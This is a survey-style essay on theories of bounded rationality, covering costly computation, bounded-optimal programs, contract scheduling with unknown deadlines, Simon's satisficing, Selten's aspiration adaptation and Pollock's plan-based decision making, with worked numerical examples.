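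Suppose the agent already has the number. One machine says "prime" and stops, another says "not prime" and stops, and one of the two is certain to be right with almost no computation. A logically omniscient agent would know which one and choose it. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by including "impossible" states of the world, such as states in which a number that is not prime counts as prime. Their agent can then be unsure about arithmetic and about how long a machine will take.

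This improves on the classical theory, but the model doesn't determine how unsure the agent should be. It allows an agent to think 9 has an even chance of being prime, just as it allows one to be unsure whether a twelve-digit number is prime. It therefore still doesn't separate excusable from inexcusable ignorance, a distinction that the digits of pi made hard to draw. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which develops the model for games, acknowledges that calculating the probabilities also takes computation, possibly a lot of it.

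The model does explain why people pay for purely computational help. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's probabilities for the secret, so they are worthless by the usual calculation, which depends only on those probabilities. But an agent with time for 2^20 attempts, about a million, is certain to open the safe with those digits and has less than a one in a million chance without them. Once the model includes the limit on attempts, the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

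### First impressions and polarised beliefs

Halpern and colleagues use the same model to explain two well-known biases. People often give too much weight to the first evidence they hear, and two people who hear the same evidence can end up disagreeing more than they did before.

Suppose the answer to some question is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can read a long list of signals, each of which is correct with probability 0.7. A correct guess is worth 1 and reading a signal costs 0.02. If the agent has to fix in advance how many signals to read, and then goes with the majority, three signals earn 0.784 − 0.06 = 0.724, five earn 0.737 and seven earn 0.734. It should read five and ignore the rest of the list. To an observer who has read everything, this looks like a bias towards first impressions. (Russell and Wefald's shortcut does badly here. After one signal, a second can at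 most produce a tie, so it never improves the guess, and the agent stops with 0.68.)

At this cost, an agent that can stop at any time does best to keep reading signals until one answer leads by three, which makes that answer about 93% probable. Suppose two jurors each stop once they reach that level of confidence. One starts out 70% confident that the defendant is innocent, and the other thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. The evidence is two signals of innocence followed by five of guilt. The first juror reaches 93% confidence in innocence after two signals and stops. The second is only 84% confident of innocence at that point, so he continues and ends up 93% confident of guilt. If listening had no cost, both would have heard all seven signals and thought guilt more likely.

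Neither juror has misjudged the evidence they heard. But the explanation is weaker once the jurors talk to each other. The first juror could then learn, with almost no effort, that someone who heard more came to the opposite view, which would be a good reason to start listening again.

### Limiting memory instead

Halpern and colleagues also describe an approach that doesn't penalize the agent for thinking but limits its memory. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as signals arrive. The economist Andrea Wilson worked out the best such machine for an agent that has to decide once between two answers after seeing many signals. Its states form a line that runs from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other. The machine ignores all but the strongest signal for each answer, and once it reaches either end of the line it very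 rarely leaves.

This also produces polarisation. Suppose two machines have states numbered 0 to 4, and one starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. Early evidence moves each down by one, so the first reaches state 0 and gets stuck there. When later evidence points the other way, the second climbs to state 4.

Agents with little memory can do surprisingly well. In one of Halpern and colleagues' experiments, a risky action yields 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, a safe action yields 0, and the times switch between good and bad with probability 0.001 each round. The agent sees informative signals only when it takes the risky action. An agent that always knew whether times were good or bad would average 0.5 per round, and one that always took the risky action would average 0. A machine with five memory states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15.

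One advantage of a memory limit is that nobody has to decide how much money a minute of thought is worth. Icard thinks a limit is enough when the theorist can list every competing use of a resource, because the comparison then includes whatever the agent gives up. Time and energy have too many uses to list, so a price has to represent them. The two approaches differ little, since charging nothing for five states and a prohibitive amount for a sixth gives the same agent as a limit of five. Bounded optimality, which defines the best agent by the best program a given machine can run, also uses a limit.

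### Charging for departures from a default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use a more abstract cost. They measure how far deliberation moves an agent away from what it would have done without deliberating. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent picks option x by default, and p(x) the probability after deliberation. The agent should choose p to maximise

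Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows as p favours options that were unlikely by default. The number β sets the price, so a higher β means cheaper deliberation. The solution is

p(x) = q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ q(x) exp(βU(x)).

This solution is optimal because the quantity to be maximised equals (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the divergence of p from the solution. The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p matches the solution.

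Suppose there are three options worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent's habits favour the worst of them.

| | Default | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option worth 1 | 60% | 44% | 7% |
| Option worth 2 | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| Option worth 3 | 10% | 20% | 66% |
| Expected utility | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Cost of deliberating | 0 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Net | 1.50 | 1.62 | 2.06 |

As β approaches zero, the agent acts on habit, and as β grows without limit, it always takes the best option. Between these extremes it chooses at random, which the classical theory never requires, because singling out one option takes more thinking than just making it more likely. Adding 100 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so the rule avoids the flaw in the approximation ratio. Multiplying every utility by ten does change them, unless the agent also divides β by ten.

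Ortega and colleagues give a simple way to carry out the rule. The agent draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, this takes 2 draws on average when β = 0.5 and 6.6 when β = 2. Checking all three options would be simpler here, but the number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are, so the method works just as well with a million. The agent does need to know how good the best option could be.

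The cost is harder to defend as a measure of the time a search takes. Ortega and colleagues derive it from assumptions under which the cost of a search is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 therefore adds the same cost as going from 2 to 4, even though it takes 500 times as long if every draw takes the same time.

They also do not think the agent should work out the trade-off itself, because maximising utility minus cost is just another problem for a perfectly rational agent. In their account, the agent keeps improving its choice until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. Only an outside observer sees what looks like a deliberate balance of costs and benefits.

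### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists use these ideas to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths set out this approach, called resource-rational analysis, in 2020. Researchers specify a task and the mental resources it uses, derive the best way to use those resources, and compare that with what people do. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as explicitly including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function.

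Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, apply the method to learning from evidence. Their agent wants its new beliefs to be close to the ones Bayes' rule prescribes, but pays λ for each unit of distance from its old beliefs. With both distances measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, the best compromise is

new probability ∝ likelihood^(1/(1+λ)) × old probability.

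An agent with limited computing power should give new evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does, but give its prior beliefs full weight. Suppose it draws a red chip from one of two equally likely bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. Bayes' rule gives the first bag a probability of 70%. With λ = 1, the agent should give it about 60%.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with earlier experiments in which people saw chips or balls and reported which bag they thought was the source. On average, people gave the evidence a weight of 0.47 and their previous beliefs 0.90, where Bayes' rule requires 1 for both. The first number fits the theory, but so would any other between 0 and 1. The second is a better test because the theory requires exactly 1, which is outside the confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91. Random error in the reported beliefs could explain some of the gap. If the gap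 is real, old evidence loses a little weight with every update and the latest evidence counts most, which is the opposite of a first-impression effect.

Zhu and Griffiths develop the analysis at greater length in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025) and find that its predictions agree with several models of the mental process itself, especially those based on approximate Bayesian inference. Liu distinguishes between looking for the best departure from Bayes' rule, as this kind of work does, and asking what a feasible procedure can implement. The distinction matters because a formula for the best departure doesn't help an agent that can't evaluate it.

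### Axioms for the cost of complexity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, do the same for expected utility minus a cost. They value a lottery P at

V(P) = Σ P(x)u(x) − c(P),

where c(P) depends only on the list of probabilities in the lottery and not on the prizes. Two of their axioms do most of the work. If two lotteries share a branch, meaning the same prize with the same probability, then replacing that prize in both with another that appears in neither does not change which one the agent prefers. And between two lotteries with the same list of probabilities, the agent prefers the one whose prizes are better in the sense of stochastic dominance, which means that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given amount, and sometimes a higher one.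 Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a technical condition on adding a new prize, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences fit the formula. Further axioms make the cost depend only on how many different prizes there are.

That last version can account for the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. Suppose utility is money and any lottery with two possible prizes, counting zero as a prize, costs k. In the first choice, the certain 3,000 is worth 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 − k. In the second, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 800 − k and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 750 − k. Any k above 200 produces both of the majority's preferences.

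But suppose k is 250, and the cost subtracted for a lottery with three prizes is 500. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,950. Raising the prize to 4,010 in half of the winning cases increases the expected payoff to 3,204, but there are now three possible prizes, so the lottery's value falls to 2,704. The agent turns down a lottery that is never worse than the other and sometimes better. This is understandable if the agent has not had time to compare the two properly. But Dong and Mononen's cost depends on the lottery, not on the time spent on it, so the agent makes the same choice however long it thinks, which is hard to defend. Their theorem, like Chambers and Echenique's, requires complete preferences over all lotteries.

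### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

If someone takes option B for an expected 11 without working out its value, a defender of these theories can say that thinking would have cost that person more than 1. If the person does work it out, the defender can say that thinking cost less than 1, so neither choice could count against these theories.

The information-theoretic version is just as flexible. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that any policy is optimal for some objective. In their formula, any choice probabilities p, so long as none is zero, are optimal if the agent's default is proportional to p(x) exp(−βU(x)). Even someone who picks the worst option 90% of the time counts as optimal if their default favors that option strongly enough.

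Halpern and Pass's discussion of health insurance is an example of this. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older faculty who already had a plan enrolled in the new ones much less often than new faculty did. The cost of studying the options explains this well. But researchers also found that people's preference for the status quo sometimes gets stronger as the number of alternatives rises. To account for this, Halpern and Pass add a cost of starting the analysis that increases with the number of alternatives. The assumption is reasonable, but they introduce it to fit the observation.

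Models that assume different costs can predict opposite mistakes. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* studies people who estimate the bias of a coin from a series of flips. People should overestimate small probabilities on average if precise beliefs are costly, and underestimate them if unpredictability is costly. Researchers can explain either result if they choose the cost after seeing the data, so they need to choose it beforehand to make a prediction that could fail.

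Icard answers the objection by measuring a physical resource, such as time or energy, and converting it into utility at a single rate for every program. The rate is often estimated from the data, but requiring a single rate still rules out many patterns of choice. For example, someone who thinks for five minutes to gain 1 unit of utility values a minute at no more than 0.2. If the same person refuses to think for two minutes to gain 1 unit, they value a minute at 0.5 or more, so no single rate fits both choices.

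Researchers can also check whether a prediction depends on the resource limits they assume. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) derives predictions from a grid of memory and computing limits, instead of fitting the limits to each participant, and tests which predictions hold across the whole range. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model people reviewing an AI assistant's suggestions. They assume that people reject suggestions by default, and that this default is stronger for larger changes. They base this assumption on separate evidence about status quo bias and mental workload, which is better than inferring the default from the choices it is supposed to explain.

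The objection therefore succeeds against models that derive the cost or the default from the behaviour in question, but not against the approach as a whole. For an agent deciding what to do, the worry is slightly different, because an agent that could choose the cost freely could excuse any amount of laziness. Icard's account helps here too, because it equates the cost of an hour of thinking with the value of what the agent would otherwise have done in that hour, which does not depend on how much the agent feels like thinking.

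Accounting for the effort of thinking is enough for Savage's bettor, but not for the bet on the 10^100-th digit of pi. An agent that has decided not to compute that digit still needs a probability for it, and accounting for effort doesn't determine that probability.

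## Choosing the best program a machine can run

An agent that works out whether each step of thinking is worthwhile also spends time working that out. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this problem by judging whole programs instead of individual choices or steps of thinking. A program determines both how the agent responds to each situation and how long it thinks first, so comparing programs already takes into account the time each one spends deciding. They call a program bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run.

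### Agents, machines and programs

The definitions start with behaviour. An agent function f specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far. Doing nothing because it is still thinking counts as an action. An environment consists of a starting state, a rule that turns the current state and the agent's action into the next state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. An agent function and an environment E together produce a history, and a utility function U gives that history a number. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face uses a class C of environments with probabilities p(E), and averages:

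V(f, C) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that f produces in E).

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest V of all. Nothing in this definition mentions computing.

The next step is to add a machine M, which runs a program l one time step at a time. At each step it takes the contents of its memory and the latest percept, and produces new memory contents and an action. It can carry out only so many instructions per step, so if the program has not reached a decision, the machine may do nothing while the world moves on. Running l on M therefore produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), and the value of the program is the value of that function:

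V(l, M, C) = V(Agent(l, M), C).

The bounded-optimal program is the l with the highest value among all programs that M can run.

Russell and Subramanian use the example of tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. They hold that no program on such a machine can play perfectly rational chess, which includes moving before the clock runs out. The perfectly rational agent function may exist mathematically, but the machine cannot implement it.

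A best program for the machine does exist, though. Eight megabytes of memory hold 2^26 (about 67 million) bits, so there are at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. That number has more than 20 million digits, but it is finite, and any finite list of scores has a highest one. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution.

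Bounded optimality guarantees only that no other program on the same machine would do better, so the best program may still be a bad one. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for suitable pairs of time limits, there are tasks where the best policy runs within the longer limit and every policy that runs within the shorter one does arbitrarily worse.

### Sorting mail against the clock

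Russell and Subramanian work out the bounded-optimal program for a simple machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. It has a set of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the finished procedure with the highest quality.

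Suppose a machine can sort a letter with a quick procedure that takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, or a slow one that takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other letter is worth 0. The best program then depends on the kind of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline known to be 5 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.1 | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
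|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

With a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If each second of computation instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time in seconds. With an uncertain deadline, a sequence of procedures can beat any single one, provided the machine receives a signal when time is up. In the example, the quick procedure finishes before the deadline 90% of the time, which gives an expected quality of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The slow procedure, run next, finishes in time in 40% of all cases and raises the quality by 0.3, which adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

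Adding up the improvements in this way also makes the best sequence easier to find. At least one optimal sequence runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, but 40 procedures still allow 2^40 such sequences, more than a trillion. Russell and Subramanian instead fill in a table with the best value that any sequence ending with a given procedure at a given time can achieve, calculating each entry from earlier ones. For n procedures with a total running time of L, the work grows in proportion to n²L. For 40 procedures with running times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40, n²L is about 1.3 million.

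They tested this in a simulation with 40 networks whose accuracy increased with running time. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

The designer can also learn the procedures and their qualities from practice letters. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε′. For example, if ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

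These programs are optimal only among fixed sequences of procedures. A program that first checked how neat the handwriting was and then picked a suitable network might do better, but the machine in the example can't run such a program.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Under strict bounded optimality, the best program can depend on tiny hardware details. If the chip in the mail sorter were 1% slower, the slow procedure would miss the 5-second deadline and the quick one would become optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality.

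Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l earns on machine M in any environment of complexity n, where n might be the number of cities in a travelling salesman problem. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster. On large enough problems, the program on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original machine. The same k and n₀ have to work against every rival. An average-case version compares expected values and does not need n₀.

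Computer scientists make the same kind of allowance when they call a sorting method optimal, and Russell and Subramanian prove that this standard is a special case of theirs. They speed up the machine rather than give the program more time because each program determines when it stops.

Unlike additive error and the approximation ratio, this measure does not depend on the choice of zero and unit for utility. Adding 100 to every utility, or multiplying every utility by ten, does not change whether the inequality holds, so the required k stays the same. The shortfall is measured in computing speed, which has a natural zero. But the definition sets no limit on k, so a program that needs a machine a trillion times faster still meets it. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous". The definition also guarantees nothing for problems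 of complexity n₀ or less, which may include all the problems the agent will face.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Some algorithms need to know at the start how long they have, and may return nothing useful if stopped early. In 1991, Russell and Zilberstein found a way to use such an algorithm when the deadline is unknown. The agent runs it repeatedly, doubling the time allowed on each run, and keeps the result of the longest run it has finished.

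Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end at seconds 1, 3, 7 and 15. If the agent has to act just before second 15, the 8-second run is unfinished and the agent has only the 4-second result. If it had known the deadline, it could have made a single run of almost 15 seconds. A machine 15/4 = 3.75 times faster would compensate for this, because it does as much computing in 4 seconds as the original machine does in 15.

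In general, the run of 2^i seconds ends at second 2^(i+1) − 1. Just before then, the longest finished run took 2^(i−1) seconds, so the agent is behind by a factor of

(2^(i+1) − 1) / 2^(i−1) = 4 − 1/2^(i−1).

This is always less than 4, so a machine four times faster is enough for any deadline after the first run. The first run can be made shorter than any useful computation, so nothing is lost before it ends. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the factor as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions.

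Doubling is also the best rate of increase. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the factor approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3 and has its minimum, 4, when b is 2. No schedule, even an irregular one, can guarantee a factor smaller than 4, according to *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024).

An agent that can predict the deadline can do better by timing a run to end just before it. If the deadline is at exactly 15 seconds, the agent has the 8-second result and is behind by a factor of less than 2. But if the deadline comes a moment earlier, the factor is back to almost 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) calls such schedules brittle and looks for ones that perform well across a range of prediction errors.

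Russell and Subramanian use doubling to build a single program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for any deadline. It runs a series of programs in turn, each asymptotically bounded-optimal for a known deadline twice as long as the previous one. The combined program needs four times the largest speedup that any component needs, so if the worst component needs a machine three times faster, the combined program needs one twelve times faster. In the mail-sorting simulation, the combined program on a machine four times faster sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs designed for each arrival rate on the original machine.

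The combined program still needs a stopping condition. A signal at the deadline is enough. If there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, someone has to set the level of quality at which the program stops, and the right level depends on how quickly the value falls.

### Who finds the program?

Bounded optimality is a standard that a real agent can meet. An agent running the best program does not have to estimate the value of computation at each step, unless doing so helps make the program good. But there is no general method for finding that program. The search was manageable for the mail sorter because its programs were sequences of ready-made procedures, whereas nobody could search through 2^67,108,864 chess programs.

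Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that the proposal only shifts the burden of computation from the agent to its designer, who also has limited resources. Choosing the best program for speed chess can be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise observe that the proposal leaves the agent's decision problem to its designer. The proposal therefore conflicts with the fourth requirement for a bounded theory, that it should not depend on first solving another, often harder, optimisation problem.

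A defender can reply that designers work offline. The designer of the mail sorter finds the best sequence before the first letter arrives, and the machine then uses it for every letter. If the design takes a million seconds of computing and the machine sorts a billion letters, that amounts to a thousandth of a second per letter, and none of it delays the sorting. Tash agrees that the designer's computing time does not count when the designer judges an agent. But someone else would have to judge whether the designer used that time well, and that person's use of time could be questioned in the same way.

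The reply is convincing for machines that do the same kind of task many times in conditions the designer can predict. It helps less when a person has to decide for themselves, or when no feasible amount of preparation would be enough. For example, no designer can compute the 10^100-th digit of pi in advance. If the bet on that digit is the only problem in the class, the bounded-optimal program is whichever one picks the better option, so a lucky guess again counts as the right choice.

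The result is more sensible if the class contains a billion such bets on different remote digits. A machine with 67 million bits of memory can't store all the answers. If no fast method predicts the digits better than chance, the machine's best program takes the certain 0.6 in most of the bets. The best program would also fill any spare memory with correct answers, which no designer could supply. Whether taking the 0.6 is right therefore depends on which other problems the designer groups with the bet, and the definition doesn't specify this grouping.

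This approach gives no advice to an agent that is already running a program. Russell accepts this, and says that rational action makes no sense as a concept for a bounded system. One can ask only which configuration would do best on average.

A program that is best on average can be a poor one in a particular situation. Suppose a chess machine has room to store only one set of opening moves, and 80% of its opponents play the opening that those moves cover. Storing them may well be the best design, but a program with different moves would do better against one of the other opponents. For an agent with no such limits, the best overall plan is also the best way to continue after any event it considered possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) finds that a form of this principle holds for policies chosen without constraints but not, in general, for constrained ones. The chess machine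 could perhaps replace its stored moves during the game, but it would then have to decide for itself whether the replacement was worth the time. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent may have to keep rewriting itself in this way if its program is too small to settle into a stable best design.

Judging programs from the outside helps when payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose one option pays 1 if the agent's program will turn it down and 0 otherwise, while another always pays 0.5. A program that takes the first option earns 0 and one that takes the second earns 0.5, so the designer should choose the second program. This creates no contradiction, because the designer can compare the two programs without predicting his or her own choice. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that designers may face the same paradoxes, for example if the payoff depends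 on a prediction of which program they will install.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the outside view, which tries different agents in the same problem, assumes the world has already been divided into an agent and everything else. They consider making that division most of the work. An agent that is part of the world cannot observe how the world would have responded to a different agent in its place, and it cannot step outside the world to think about how it should think.

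## Good-enough choice, and the problem of deciding how to decide

Counting the effort of thinking against the benefits of a decision changes what an agent maximises, and bounded optimality leaves the maximising to a designer. Herbert Simon thought that agents could choose without maximising. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes an agent that sorts possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with its aspiration level as the dividing line. The agent examines its options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This procedure is now called satisficing.

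Satisficing saves work because the agent can stop without knowing anything about the options it has not examined. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 lines of play, but when he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an agent that keeps failing eventually finds something it can accept. The agent can also look for options it had not considered. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its standards.

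### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a house sale. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, must accept or reject it on the spot, and must sell within five days. She starts with an aspiration level of $18,000, lowers it by $1,000 a day, and on the fifth day accepts any offer. The first four offers are $14,200, $16,500, $15,800 and $16,900. She rejects the first three and accepts the fourth, because by then her aspiration level is $15,000. She would therefore miss a higher offer on the fifth day, even one of $19,000.

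A seller who knew how likely each offer was could calculate the lowest price to accept each day. Simon shows that this price equals what she can expect to get by rejecting that day's offer and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose every offer between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. Waiting until day five brings $15,000 on average, so on day four she should accept anything above that. She then has an even chance of selling on day four, for $17,500 on average, and an even chance of selling on day five, for $15,000 on average. Her expected price is therefore $16,250, which is the lowest she should accept on day three. The lowest prices to accept on days two and one are about $16,953 and $17,417, and the policy earns $17,751 on average.

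The satisficing seller's standards, which she chose without knowing any of this, earn only $19 less. But she was lucky in her market.

| Range of offers | Satisficing seller's average | Best possible average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $20,000 | $17,732 | $17,751 | $19 |
| $10,000 to $14,000 | $12,000 | $13,100 | $1,100 |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | $25,000 | $27,751 | $2,751 |

Simon recommends that a seller without this information start with a high standard, watch the offers and adjust. This helps in the second market, where she would lower her standard faster after a few low offers. It cannot help in the third, because the first offer satisfies her and ends the search. If she starts too low, she can correct the mistake only when she sells another house.

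An economist might reply that satisficing is just optimal search without the calculation, and that the best aspiration level balances the gain from better offers against the loss from waiting. Simon agrees that an agent could calculate the best degree of persistence if it could measure both, but he argues that the agent generally doesn't know these quantities and still has to choose.

### Where satisficing runs into trouble

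In the bet on a remote digit of pi, satisficing gives a sensible answer. An agent that wants at least 0.8 finds that neither option guarantees it. The agent lowers its standard until the certain 0.6 is good enough, and takes it without needing a probability for the digit. But if the certain payment were only 0.1, the agent would lower its standard to 0.1 and take that, even though the bet on the digit looks about as good as a coin toss for 1. If the standard falls in small enough steps, Simon's procedure always leads to the option with the best worst outcome. The agent could apply its standard to expected payoffs instead, but then it would need a probability for the digit.

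Accepting less than the best does not always make a problem easy either. Suppose a salesperson had a fast method for telling whether there is a round trip shorter than a given length. If the shortest trip is a whole number of kilometres below 1,000, ten answers would be enough to find its exact length, since each can halve the remaining range. A fast method for meeting every achievable aspiration would therefore also be a fast method for finding the optimum. Without one, the salesperson has to lower the aspiration to whatever the search finds, and Simon's theory sets no limit on how far it might fall.

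### Several goals without a common scale

The economist Reinhard Selten took Simon's idea further in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), which describes bounded rationality as a theory of non-optimising procedures. On this view, bounded rationality does not include solving an optimisation problem with an extra constraint for the agent's limited computing power, because the agent cannot solve that problem either.

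Selten's main argument against the Bayesian theory is that it requires consistent judgements, and that checking a body of preferences or probabilities for consistency is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, no feasible method can check every case. This is a good reason not to expect people to find and remove all their inconsistencies. But an agent can be consistent without checking, so the argument doesn't show that consistency is unattainable. For example, someone who always prefers more money to less has consistent preferences among sums of money and never needs to test them.

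Selten and Heinz Sauermann published an alternative, aspiration adaptation theory, in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) gives a more formal version. The agent has several goals and no rate at which to trade one for another. Each goal has a scale of possible targets, and the agent changes one target at a time, by one step.

Suppose a firm has targets for profit and market share. It could make €1 million with up to 25% of the market, €2 million with up to 20%, €3 million with up to 15% or €4 million with up to 10%, but it doesn't know this in advance. It starts from last year's targets of €1 million and 10%. Market share is the more urgent goal until it reaches 15%, and profit is more urgent after that. The firm raises the share target to 15%, which is feasible, and then raises the profit target to €2 million and then €3 million. It finds that it can't reach €4 million with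 a 15% share, or a 20% share with €3 million, so it stops and carries out the plan. A firm that starts with targets it cannot meet first lowers one designated goal, the retreat variable, until the targets become feasible.

This takes little work. Five goals with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations of targets, but the agent can climb from the lowest to the highest in 45 steps, with at most five checks per step. The result depends on how the agent ranks its goals by urgency. If the firm had always put market share first, it would have stopped at €1 million and 25%. The theory has no utility function that could rank this result against €3 million and 15%.

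Selten describes two experiments. In one, participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods, knowing what influenced what but not by how much. In the other, they ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. They chose their own goals, and the software told them whether their targets were feasible and whether they could raise any of them. Over 90% of the goal systems they settled on had more than one goal. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts, raising exactly one target when they could, lowering exactly one when they had to, and otherwise moving on to the next period. The most successful monopolist earned more than 94% of the maximum profit.

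In the crisis experiment, a control group chose investments directly, without setting goals. These participants took more and more risk as quiet periods went by, while those who set goals kept their risk more level. Selten's explanation is that setting a target for the losses the firm could survive reminded people that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods. Someone using a theory of optimal choice might easily miss this practical benefit. But the software in these experiments worked out what was feasible, which may be the hardest part.

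An agent whose target can always fall may also end up accepting an option that nobody should accept. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) adds fixed minimum levels to Selten's theory, so that its small AI model can reject every proposed action if each would fall below at least one minimum.

### Improving a plan piece by piece

Simon and Selten's agents cannot find the best option, and the philosopher John Pollock doubts that one exists. In *Against Optimality*, he first argues that agents should choose plans, not single actions. Suppose a truck has to carry gold worth 10 and silver worth 6. Each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once would do an expected 4 worth of damage to the springs. The best single action is to take both on one trip, which earns 11, compared with 9 for taking only the gold and 5 for taking only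 the silver. But a plan to take them on two separate trips earns 14.

Pollock then argues that agents can't rank plans by expected value either. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 5 and delivery to office 2 is worth 4, so office 1 seems the better choice. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery, which is worth 3, is worth 7 in total. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 8, but adding another errand to the plan for office 2 could make that plan better again. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan is better, the robot can't accept any plan. Banning plans that combine unrelated errands would not help, because the two trips with gold and silver are such a plan.

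The problem would disappear if the agent compared only complete plans for the rest of its existence, because nothing can be added to a complete plan. But such a plan has to cover every situation the agent might meet. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each push costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. People quickly see that they should push each button once and never look, which earns $15,900 on average. A plan covering every state of knowledge the player could reach would need more than 10^744 entries. People do well because they consider only the situations their plan could lead to.

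In place of optimality, Pollock proposes what he calls locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan M, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. When it thinks of a change C, it calculates

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with the change) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value and MEV is the marginal expected value of the change. It is rational to make the change if this number is positive. A robot that has already planned to recharge and to deliver to office 2 has a master plan worth 7. Switching to office 1 adds 1, so it should switch. A change can remove some plans and add others, as when the truck's owner replaces one trip with two and gains 3.

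The master plan stays manageable because it covers only what the agent has thought about. Thirty plans with ten instructions each make a master plan of 300 instructions. The agent never finishes improving it, and when it has to act, it uses the best version so far. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer rejects any plan that falls below a set standard and stops looking once it finds one that meets the standard. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it whenever it finds a better one.

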